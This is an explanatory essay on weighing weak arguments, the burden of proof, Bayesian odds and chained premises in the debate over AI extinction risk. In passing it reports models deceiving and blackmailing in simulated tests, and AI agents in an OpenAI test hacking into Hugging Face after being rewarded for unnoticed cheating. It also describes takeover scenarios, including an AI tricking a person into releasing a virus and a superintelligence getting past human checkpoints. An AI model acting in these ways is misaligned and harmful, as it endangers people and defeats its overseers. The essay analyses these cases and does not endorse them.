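# Burden of proof and the weight of weak arguments in disputes over speculative catastrophes

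## What is disputed, and the concepts needed to judge it

A catastrophe claim is a claim that some development will or may cause an extreme and irreversible loss, such as human extinction. People have made such claims about particle colliders and environmental damage. Some are supported only by a collection of individually weak arguments, without precedent or decisive evidence. Anyone judging such a claim needs a way to estimate its probability and a rule for who has to prove what. The most prominent current case is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone.

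That claim reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He gave the figure as his personal view and called the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had already estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as much as 20%. Estimates in circulation ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and L’Express asked in *La probabilité que l’IA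 détruise l’humanité* how anyone could calculate such a probability.

The estimates are not all for the same event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of lectures from November, the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he counts it as a disaster even if they do not. In September, the month he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió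 de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he put the risk of a takeover in the following year at about 10%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

Critics ask what evidence supports any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reposted an essay they had published two years earlier because they found the new estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, listeners would ask for evidence, and that a probability carries no authority by itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has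 to be one that somebody could prove or disprove.

The people who give the estimates concede much of this. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. So nobody in this exchange claims to have measured the risk. The dispute is about how much weight to give an unmeasured estimate and what actions it can justify.

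### Why the usual evidence is missing

Insurers estimate how likely a driver is to crash from the records of thousands of similar drivers. No such record exists for asteroid impacts large enough to end humanity, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow that astronomers can still estimate the risk, because the system is purely physical and they can combine observation with a theory they trust. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases to count and no theory that predicts what a machine more capable than its makers will do.

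Extinction would also happen only once. Weather forecasters improve because they can check their forecasts against the weather every day. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance within the decade will never get such useful feedback. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if it doesn't, the result will reveal little about the forecast's accuracy because the forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance.

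Nor can anyone run the decisive test, which would be to build an AI system that outmatches humanity and release it to see whether humanity survives. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, can push a prototype until something breaks. Researchers can stress-test existing models, and have seen them deceive and blackmail in simulated settings. These results bear on the catastrophe claim only if later, far more capable systems will behave the same way outside the laboratory, and people disagree about whether they will. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, argues that commentators have stretched test results far beyond the conditions in which they were observed.

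The lack of ordinary evidence is not itself a reason to think the claim false, since that evidence would be missing whether or not the claim were true. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize such claims, grant that by the time concrete evidence exists it may be too late. They also point out that governments don't spend much effort on alien invasion, even though the same excuse for missing evidence applies there.

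### Three questions that run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: how probable the catastrophe is, whether the burden of proof falls on those who warn of it or those who say there is little to fear, and what people should do in the meantime.

Questions about probability, action and the burden of proof are easily merged, as in a passage from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He holds that the basic case for danger is compelling though not certain, which is a claim about probability. He adds that the stakes are high, which bears on what to do. He concludes that people should want very strong evidence before they decide there is nothing to worry about, which assigns the burden of proof. A reader could accept his estimate of the danger and reject his rule about the burden of proof, or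 the other way round.

People do answer the questions separately. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says that he does not know how worried he ought to be. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are so high, and the answer so unclear to him, that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. To show that a contribution from mathematicians would be worth making, he calculates that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That figure depends on the size of the reduction and hardly at all on the initial risk, provided the initial risk was at least as large as the reduction. He leaves open whether mathematicians can achieve such a reduction.

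Narayanan and Kapoor object when a government restricts what people may do on the basis of a probability of AI extinction that it cannot explain to them. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity or as a help to private decision makers. Even a high probability would not by itself settle what to do. Someone who believes the risk is 20% may still doubt that one company should slow down alone if a rival would carry on.

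In a comparison that many readers probably found decisive, Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody would board. But the example is persuasive partly because of the third question, since a passenger who stays on the ground loses little. People disagree about how much would be lost by holding back advanced AI, and the 10% figure doesn't measure it.

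### Possible and likely

The phrase "AI could kill everyone" can mean that such a catastrophe is possible or, more strongly, that it is likely. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book on the subject, made the stronger claim when he told Scripps News that extinction is the most likely outcome.

The modest claim, that a catastrophe is possible, needs only one coherent story that contradicts no known fact. By that standard, an attack by a hostile alien fleet is also possible. The strong claim, that the catastrophe is probable, needs reasons to think that this story, or some other story with the same ending, is more likely than not to come true. People often offer evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second.

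People usually argue for speculative catastrophes by describing scenarios. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI system that tricks a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. If he is right that nothing rules this out, he has shown that it could happen, but not how probable it is. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, answered that building a working pathogen depends on getting sequence, temperature and order right, and that existing law controls the supplies for chemical weapons. These obstacles would make the scenario harder to carry out, which counts against the strong claim that it is probable, but they don't refute the modest claim that it is possible.

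Soares does not want to rest his case on particular routes, since he expects a self-improving system to find methods that no human has thought of. Coxon has conceded that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", as Gulf News reported in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. If they are right, rebutting scenarios one by one will not refute the strong claim, and support for that claim has to come from something other than scenarios.

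Both sides can confuse the claim that a catastrophe is likely with the weaker claim that it can't be ruled out. A speaker may assert that catastrophe is likely and, when challenged, retreat to saying that nobody can rule it out, a move philosophers call a motte-and-bailey. A critic makes the opposite mistake when he shows that catastrophe is not likely and concludes that there is nothing to guard against.

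Hubinger's "above 10%" falls between the claim that a catastrophe is possible and the claim that it is likely. Few people would call a one-in-ten event likely, but an argument that shows only that an event is possible does not establish a 10% chance, since a one-in-a-million event is also possible.

### Bayes' rule, odds and bits

To say how far an argument does reach, one needs a way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, supplies it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

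new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express the prior probability, the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence under review. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A tenant wonders whether there are mice in the kitchen. One flat in ten in the building has them, so the prior probability is 10% and the odds are 1 to 9. This week the tenant hears scratching behind the wall. Suppose people with mice hear scratching in 60 weeks out of 100, and people without mice hear it in 15, because of pipes and neighbours. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4, so the new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the tenant had heard no scratching that week, the ratio would have been 40 divided by 85, a little under one half, and the probability would have dropped to about 5%. In a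 newer building, where one flat in a hundred has mice, the same scratching would raise the probability only from 1% to about 4%. Two tenants can therefore agree on how strongly scratching indicates mice and still disagree on how likely mice are, because they started from different priors.

The ratio compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false, and public argument tends to supply only one of the two. In the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during a test at OpenAI, as the L.A. Times recounts in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano reads the attack as following nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, without the ambition to take over. He adds that recent events in the field are roughly what one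 might expect to see shortly before something very bad. His comments bear on the first probability. Writers in Breakthrough Journal address the second. They write that training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, that the agents faced impossible tasks in a poorly secured enclosure, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its standard safeguards, so the behaviour was unsurprising even if no catastrophe is looming. To the extent that both accounts hold, the ratio is close to 1 and the incident should not change anyone's estimate much. If such behaviour would be rare in a world where people can keep AI under control, the ratio is larger.

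Because the rule multiplies, it helps to count in doublings. One bit of evidence is a doubling of the odds. In general the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio: the scratching, with its ratio of 4, was worth two bits, and evidence with a ratio of 1 is worth nothing. Evidence against a claim has a negative number of bits. A weak argument, taken here as one with a likelihood ratio of up to about 3, supplies at most 1.6 bits. What a given number of bits does to a probability depends on where it started:

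| Evidence in favour | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 0.8% | 7% | 47% |
| 5 bits | 32 | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| 7 bits | 128 | 11% | 56% | 93% |

Two of the figures that L'Express lists, 0.1% and 10%, are about 6.8 bits apart. That is slightly less than the gap between two camps of forecasters who settled on 0.12% and 20%. Moving from one in a million, which is enough for the modest claim, to 10% takes almost 17 bits, and moving from there to even odds takes only about three more. Christiano gave 4% in September and about 10% in November. If both figures refer to the same event over the same length of time, which is not certain, the change is 1.4 bits, which is within the range of a single weak argument.

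It also shows how little we can learn from time passing without a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance in the coming decade and another gives it 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of 1.1, or about a seventh of a bit.

To apply Bayes' rule, people have to supply a prior probability and a likelihood ratio for the disputed argument. The rule does not determine either, and in disputes about AI people supply very different values.

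### Burden and standard of proof

Agreeing on a probability does not settle which side wins the argument. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if neither makes its case. In a criminal court, the prosecution bears this burden, so the defendant is acquitted if the evidence is inconclusive.

The standard of proof is how strong a case must be to meet that burden. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

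Lawyers split the burden of proof into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade, but people in public disputes over catastrophe rarely state even one rule openly. Bengio puts the burden on those who say there is nothing to worry about, and asks them for "very strong evidence". Narayanan and Kapoor put it on forecasters whose numbers would guide policy, and ask for a justification that a government could give to the people the policy would disadvantage. Xing varies the standard with the occasion. He told Scripps News that loose talk about an unfathomable superintelligence is fine in conversation or even a debate, but that legislation needs measurable evidence.

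These choices can matter more than the estimate. Suppose everybody accepted a 10% chance of extinction. Those who warn of it would lose if they had to show that it is more likely than not, but developers would lose if they had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it will not happen, because a one-in-ten chance is a reasonable doubt.

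## Separating chains of premises from separate arguments

People usually present the case for a catastrophe as a collection of statements, without saying how the statements are related. Some are premises in a chain, and the conclusion follows only if all of them hold, so a critic who refutes one defeats the whole argument. Others are separate arguments, each of which still supports the conclusion if a critic refutes the rest.

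### Laying out a case

Suppose a villager argues that her village will flood this winter because the river will rise by three metres, the barrier won't hold it, and the pumps won't clear the water in time. These premises form a chain, because her argument needs all three to be true. She adds that the village has flooded in four of the past twenty winters. That is a separate argument, because it still gives some reason to expect a flood even if she is wrong about the pumps.

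The same distinction applies to arguments about AI. Larsen's story of the deadly virus is a chain of premises, since the AI system has to attempt the trick, somebody has to fall for it, and the virus has to work. Christiano's reading of the attack on Hugging Face is a separate argument, because it would be unaffected if biologists showed that no such virus could work.

Probabilities along a chain multiply, and each has to be conditional on the steps before it:

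P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Suppose the river has a 20% chance of rising three metres, the barrier fails half the time when it does, and the pumps then fail 60% of the time. The chance of a flood by this route is 6%. The barrier may fail in only 10% of all winters, but that figure includes winters when the river stayed low. Using it instead of 50% would give 1.2%, which is five times too low. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves the general rule and notes that it doesn't require the steps to be independent. If one step makes the next more likely, ignoring the link makes the answer too low.

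If a conclusion depends on a chain of six premises, each with a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chain gives it a probability of only 1.6%. But six separate arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being sound, make it more credible than any one of them would alone.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues for the risk of AI catastrophe through a much-discussed chain of six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

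| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
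| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity, which does not require that everyone die. The 65% for the fourth premise is the chance that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage if the first three premises are true, not the overall chance of such damage. Carlsmith gave a probability of 21% to the first three premises all being true.

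He offered the 5% as a rough estimate. With low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also called the product a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if some of the six premises were false, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The 5% is therefore one careful person's estimate from April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and doesn't represent his later view.

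Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and thought its estimate of about 5% was much too low. Carlsmith had also condensed his case to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. He then chose numbers off the cuff for the six-premise version and got 69%. He had expected the longer version to give a lower result, and he suspected that both of his results were too low.

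Changing the layout accounts for the difference between 77% and 69%, which is a factor of about 1.5 in the odds, or a little over half a bit. The difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% is about six bits. These figures for the layout are only one person's quick guesses, but they suggest that the number of steps explains a small part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares, and that most of it concerns AI itself.

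Soares suspected that the layout had done more harm when Carlsmith used it. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each step will put each probability near 50%, which yields 1 in 64 over six steps and 1 in 8 over three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two values. But his six probabilities range from 40% to 95% and he gave reasons for them, so the 5% is weak evidence that he simply chose something near 50% each time.

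Soares had a better point about the fifth premise. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage and yet be unable to finish humanity off, so the fifth premise is likely to hold if the fourth does. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising the fifth premise to reflect a stronger correlation with the fourth. Doubling its probability from 40% to 80% would by itself raise the overall product to 10%.

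### Chains as an argument against catastrophe

Sceptics use chains too, since a catastrophe that needs many things to go wrong looks improbable. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a series of hardware, software and other conditions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human work. Under the heading "Is our framework a trick?", the paper concedes that once a reader accepts such a structure, a low probability is nearly guaranteed.

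In their defence, they say they used properly conditional probabilities. For instance, they think the world is much more likely to build chip factories and power plants at a far faster pace if the earlier steps have happened. They also applied the same steps to the year 2100, and their probabilities for hardware and software research rose substantially. This shows that the method can produce larger numbers, but not that they raised the 2043 figures far enough.

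A more popular version uses no numbers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls it the checkpoints for intervention argument and reconstructs it from remarks in the press and in books. Before a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything) could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so humanity can prevent the disaster.

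The psychologist Steven Pinker relies on the earliest checkpoint, arguing that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors rely on later ones, arguing that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and chips. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, though mainly from people who misuse AI.

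Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists from the later ones, which they doubt would work. A system that far outclasses people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion and impersonate humans, and so get resources without anybody knowingly handing them over. If so, the later checkpoints are not independent, because the ability that defeats one would probably defeat the rest. Four checkpoints may then protect people little better than one.

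Their reply doesn't affect Pinker's checkpoint, since nobody has to outwit a machine that doesn't exist yet. But the argument's conclusion is only that people can refrain from building the machine. Estimating the risk also requires judging whether they will, and their ability to refrain is little evidence of that.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, rejects the whole method of multiplying probabilities across stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a reference wiki, quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". The complaint is that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by listing the stages leading to it, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Events that later happen can be made to look just as improbable this way.

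His main example is Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to an extract in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six successive stages of the contest, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving them all.

Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't show that Silver's estimate was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The later stages are better evidence. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and Silver's scheme implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver had by then departed from his own scheme. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016)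 reports that in early January, before any state had voted, he put Trump's chance at 12% or 13%. His scheme, with four stages remaining at 50% each, would have given 6%.

Silver later admitted that he had used no statistical model and had turned subjective odds into percentages. There was little data for a model, since the modern nomination process dates only to 1972. The MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

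#### Conditional probabilities set too low

Silver knew that the probability of each later stage should be conditional on Trump surviving the earlier ones, but it is hard to imagine that condition vividly enough. A forecaster in August 2015 who tries to picture Trump the following April tends to picture the candidate he already knows, rather than one who has defied expectations four times in a row.

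Carlsmith suggested, in his exchange with Soares, that a good layout would state whatever links the stages as a separate premise. For Trump, that premise might be that he was a really effective campaigner. Suppose the chance of that was 20%, that an effective campaigner passes each stage 90% of the time, and that otherwise Trump would pass each stage 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but they give him a 50% chance of passing the first stage, as Silver did.

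| Stage, given that he passed the earlier ones | Silver | With a possible hidden strength |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 58% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 68% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 77% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 83% |
| Endgame | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

Each success makes it more likely that Trump has the hidden strength, which raises his chance of passing the later stages. His overall chance comes out seven times higher, although his chance of passing the first stage is unchanged. Other invented figures would give other answers, but whenever the stages share a cause, the probability of passing each one should rise with every earlier success.

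Soares makes a similar argument about Carlsmith's premises. If the early stages of someone's prediction come true, the reasoning behind it was probably at least partly right, so the later stages deserve more credence. Carlsmith agreed, but only to a point, because how hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection with how soon it arrives or how well governments respond. In his view, success at one step would make the others more likely mainly by showing that a particular forecaster understands the subject.

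#### Other routes left out

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises gives the probability of only one route to the outcome. Silver's sixth stage, the endgame, was a possible fight at the party convention, but Trump had collected so many delegates by then that no fight took place and he never needed to survive that stage. The villager's chain gave a 6% chance of a flood, while the record of four floods in twenty winters suggests a chance nearer 20%. Part of the gap may come from causes she never mentioned, such as blocked drains.

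Carlsmith acknowledged this error when he called his figure a lower bound, but he and Soares disagree about how large the error is. Soares says in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that most possible outcomes are ruinous and only a narrow path leads to survival. Carlsmith doubts that the scenarios outside his premises account for anything close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, correcting for them would at most double his figure.

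#### Steps split at will

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow over a street of twenty houses. For the whole street to get wet, it must rain over the first house, the second, and so on to the twentieth. If it rains over one house, it will almost certainly rain next door. If that probability is 99.9% for each further house, the chance that the whole street gets wet is 29%, so splitting the forecast into twenty conditions barely changes the estimate.

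A forecaster who thinks 99.9% is too confident might write 90% instead. His chance of rain along the whole street then falls to 4%. If he treats dry weather the same way, the chance that the whole street stays dry falls from 70% to about 9%, and he has to believe that tomorrow will most likely be wet at some houses and dry at others. These changes come entirely from nineteen small errors in the same direction, and a longer street would have made the result worse.

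This error tempts anyone who wants a low estimate, because every extra step lowers it, but other people can make it too. Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky also criticized, had estimated in stages the probability that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he wanted it to work, chose in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have done so if his estimate had been high enough. He still thinks stages are useful, because someone guessing about something large and uncertain has little to go on, and working through the steps guards against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much a plan requires.

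Kaufman's defence is reasonable, and Yudkowsky's ban on the method goes too far. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the errors come from the numbers people put into it. Someone who refuses to list any steps may overlook a real obstacle. Carlsmith points out that reducing an argument to very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions must hold for the conclusion to be true.

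A long argument is weak if it contains many steps that could still fail after all the earlier ones have held, but length alone does not make it weak. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Those are several unlikely things that no rewording can reduce to one, whereas the twenty houses are really one thing.

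### Listing safeguards instead of steps

The same arithmetic can start from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, list four ways in which humanity might be saved over the next few thousand years:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity
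- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The paper's definition of destruction includes extinction, near-extinction, and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices.

If each of the four safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. At 50% each, it is 6%. At 10% each, it is one in ten thousand. Differences of opinion about each safeguard therefore compound into much larger differences about the result.

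Cappelen and colleagues think the last set of figures reflects unreasonable confidence, given the challenges they raise for every safeguard, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They point out that to put the risk below 5%, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that science or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful must still believe that the other two safeguards together would work at least 75% of the time.

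In both this layout and Carlsmith's, disaster requires everything on the list to go wrong, although the two look like opposites. His first premise, that powerful systems become possible, is roughly the failure of a scientific barrier. But with Carlsmith's list the reader judges how likely each step toward catastrophe is, and with this one, how likely each rescue is. Someone who finds each step speculative may find each rescue speculative too, and the two reactions lead to very different estimates of the total risk.

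Listing safeguards does not remove the errors of multiplication either. Six safeguards that each fail half the time give a risk of 1.6%, just as Silver's stages did. Omissions now have the opposite effect, because leaving out a safeguard makes the risk look too high. A fifth safeguard with an even chance of working would halve the 6% to 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow that other survival stories may exist, but they see no obvious reason why adding them would vindicate the strong optimist.

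Soares would restructure the argument so that survival requires several conditions to hold together, and disaster follows if any one fails. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that handles the problem competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he says are not his own, give a 22.5% chance of survival. Whether to use his structure or that of Cappelen and colleagues depends on whether, in the case of AI, one success would be enough to save humanity or several are needed at once.

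### Testing whether a step is necessary

To find out whether a step belongs in a chain, suppose that it is false while the earlier steps are true, and estimate the conclusion again. If the conclusion becomes nearly impossible, the step is necessary and its probability should multiply the rest. If the conclusion hardly changes, the step only adds detail. The full calculation counts both cases:

P(conclusion) = P(step) × P(conclusion, given the step) + P(no step) × P(conclusion, given no step)

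Suppose a hostile and very capable AI system already exists and has a 20% chance of being able to get the deadly virus in Larsen's story made. If it can, a catastrophe follows 30% of the time. If the virus is a necessary link in the chain, the risk of catastrophe is 6%, and a biologist who proved the virus impossible would lower it to zero. But if the system would find another weapon and cause a catastrophe 25% of the time when it couldn't get the virus made, the risk is 26%, and the same proof would lower it only to 25%.

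Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises pass the test fairly well. He argues that practically any scenario in which AI systems seize power from humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control. His second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build the systems, does less well, because somebody might build them out of scientific curiosity. A premise like that needs a separate estimate of the danger if it is false.

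A step can be necessary to an argument and still not need to be listed separately with its own probability. If it is raining in the neighbour's garden, for example, it is almost certainly raining in yours, because the rain is unlikely to stop at the fence. When a step could fail only in some far-fetched way once the earlier steps are true, it is safer to merge it with the one before it, because people can't be relied on to give it a probability as high as 99.9%.

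## Choosing a starting probability for an event without precedent

Laying out an argument's premises shows what it depends on, but applying Bayes' rule also requires a prior probability. The tenant who suspected mice could base one on how many other flats in the building had them, but there is no similar record of how often machines have killed off the species that built them. People therefore take their priors from looser comparisons, from other people's opinions, or from a rule about what to believe when one knows nothing. These methods give answers from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so a reader who picks one without noticing may have largely decided the question before hearing any argument.

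### The extraordinary-claims maxim

The usual argument for starting with a low probability is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made that sentence famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued that people should believe a report of a miracle only if its being false would be a greater miracle. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put numbers to the idea in an 1814 essay on probability.

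One of Laplace's examples is an urn with 999 black balls and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten says that it is white. The odds of a white ball were 1 to 999 before he spoke. His report has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds to 9 to 999, a probability of a little under 1%, so he is almost certainly wrong even though he is fairly reliable.

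In terms of odds, the maxim means that evidence must have a combined likelihood ratio greater than the prior odds against a claim to make the claim more likely than not. Someone who starts at 1% needs a ratio above 99, or about 6.6 bits, and someone who starts at 0.1% needs a ratio above 999, or about ten bits. That ratio can come from one decisive observation or from many weak arguments, provided the arguments are independent enough for their ratios to be multiplied.

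Evidence that is extraordinary in this sense can look ordinary. Laplace also imagined an urn with a thousand numbered tickets and a witness who reports that number 79 was drawn. That draw was as improbable beforehand as the white ball, yet the same witness now has a 90% chance of being right. If he had misread another ticket, he could have named any of 999 wrong numbers and would rarely have said 79, so his report has a likelihood ratio of about 9,000. How hard a claim is to establish therefore depends on both its prior probability and how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

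The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applies the maxim to AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In the reconstruction, Andreessen states that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models added the unstated premise that AI doom is such a claim, because his argument needs it. The wording comes from the reconstruction and may not match his.

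The argument depends mainly on the unstated premise that AI doom deserves a low prior. Hardly anyone needs to dispute the maxim, since it follows from Bayes' rule, but people do dispute this premise, and the maxim doesn't settle it. Speakers often leave out premises, as Andreessen did. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions they extracted from the podcast relied on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

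### Past inventions and extinct species

The obvious way to show that a claim is extraordinary is to find a reference class, a set of similar past cases, in which the claimed event almost never happened. The blogger Scott Alexander states the sceptics' argument for them in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023): people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%.

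Even if AI belongs with those inventions, a hundred safe ones do not justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of times an event has happened and divides by the number of trials plus two. No extinctions in a hundred inventions gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. The rule ignores everything except the record, so it overstates the risk from an invention like the printing press. The result also depends on how many inventions are counted. A list of a thousand gives about 0.1%, which is 3.3 bits lower, and nothing determines which list is right.

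Alexander then offers a rival reference class. He says that about a dozen times, a species of early human has given rise to a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and that each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. This puts the rate near 100%, or 93% by Laplace's rule. His own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 33%, and he uses the example to show how easily either side can find a class that suits it. Users of the online forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

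His rival reference class is weaker than it sounds, because the fossil record seldom reveals why an early human species disappeared, and no such species designed its successor. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together worried experts and sceptical forecasters. The worried side relied on a better-documented pattern, that many of a continent's large mammals often died out when humans arrived.

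That reference class can also be redrawn, since humans have lived alongside rats for a very long time without wiping them out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the Institute's project, quotes a sceptic who asks who would try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. One of the worried participants lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared.

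A reader who can't decide between the two classes might take a weighted average. Giving the inventions 90% of the weight and the successor species 10% produces a prior of about 10%, while giving the species only 1% produces about 2%. The prior depends almost entirely on the weight given to the successor species, and starting at 0.1% requires a weight below about one in a thousand.
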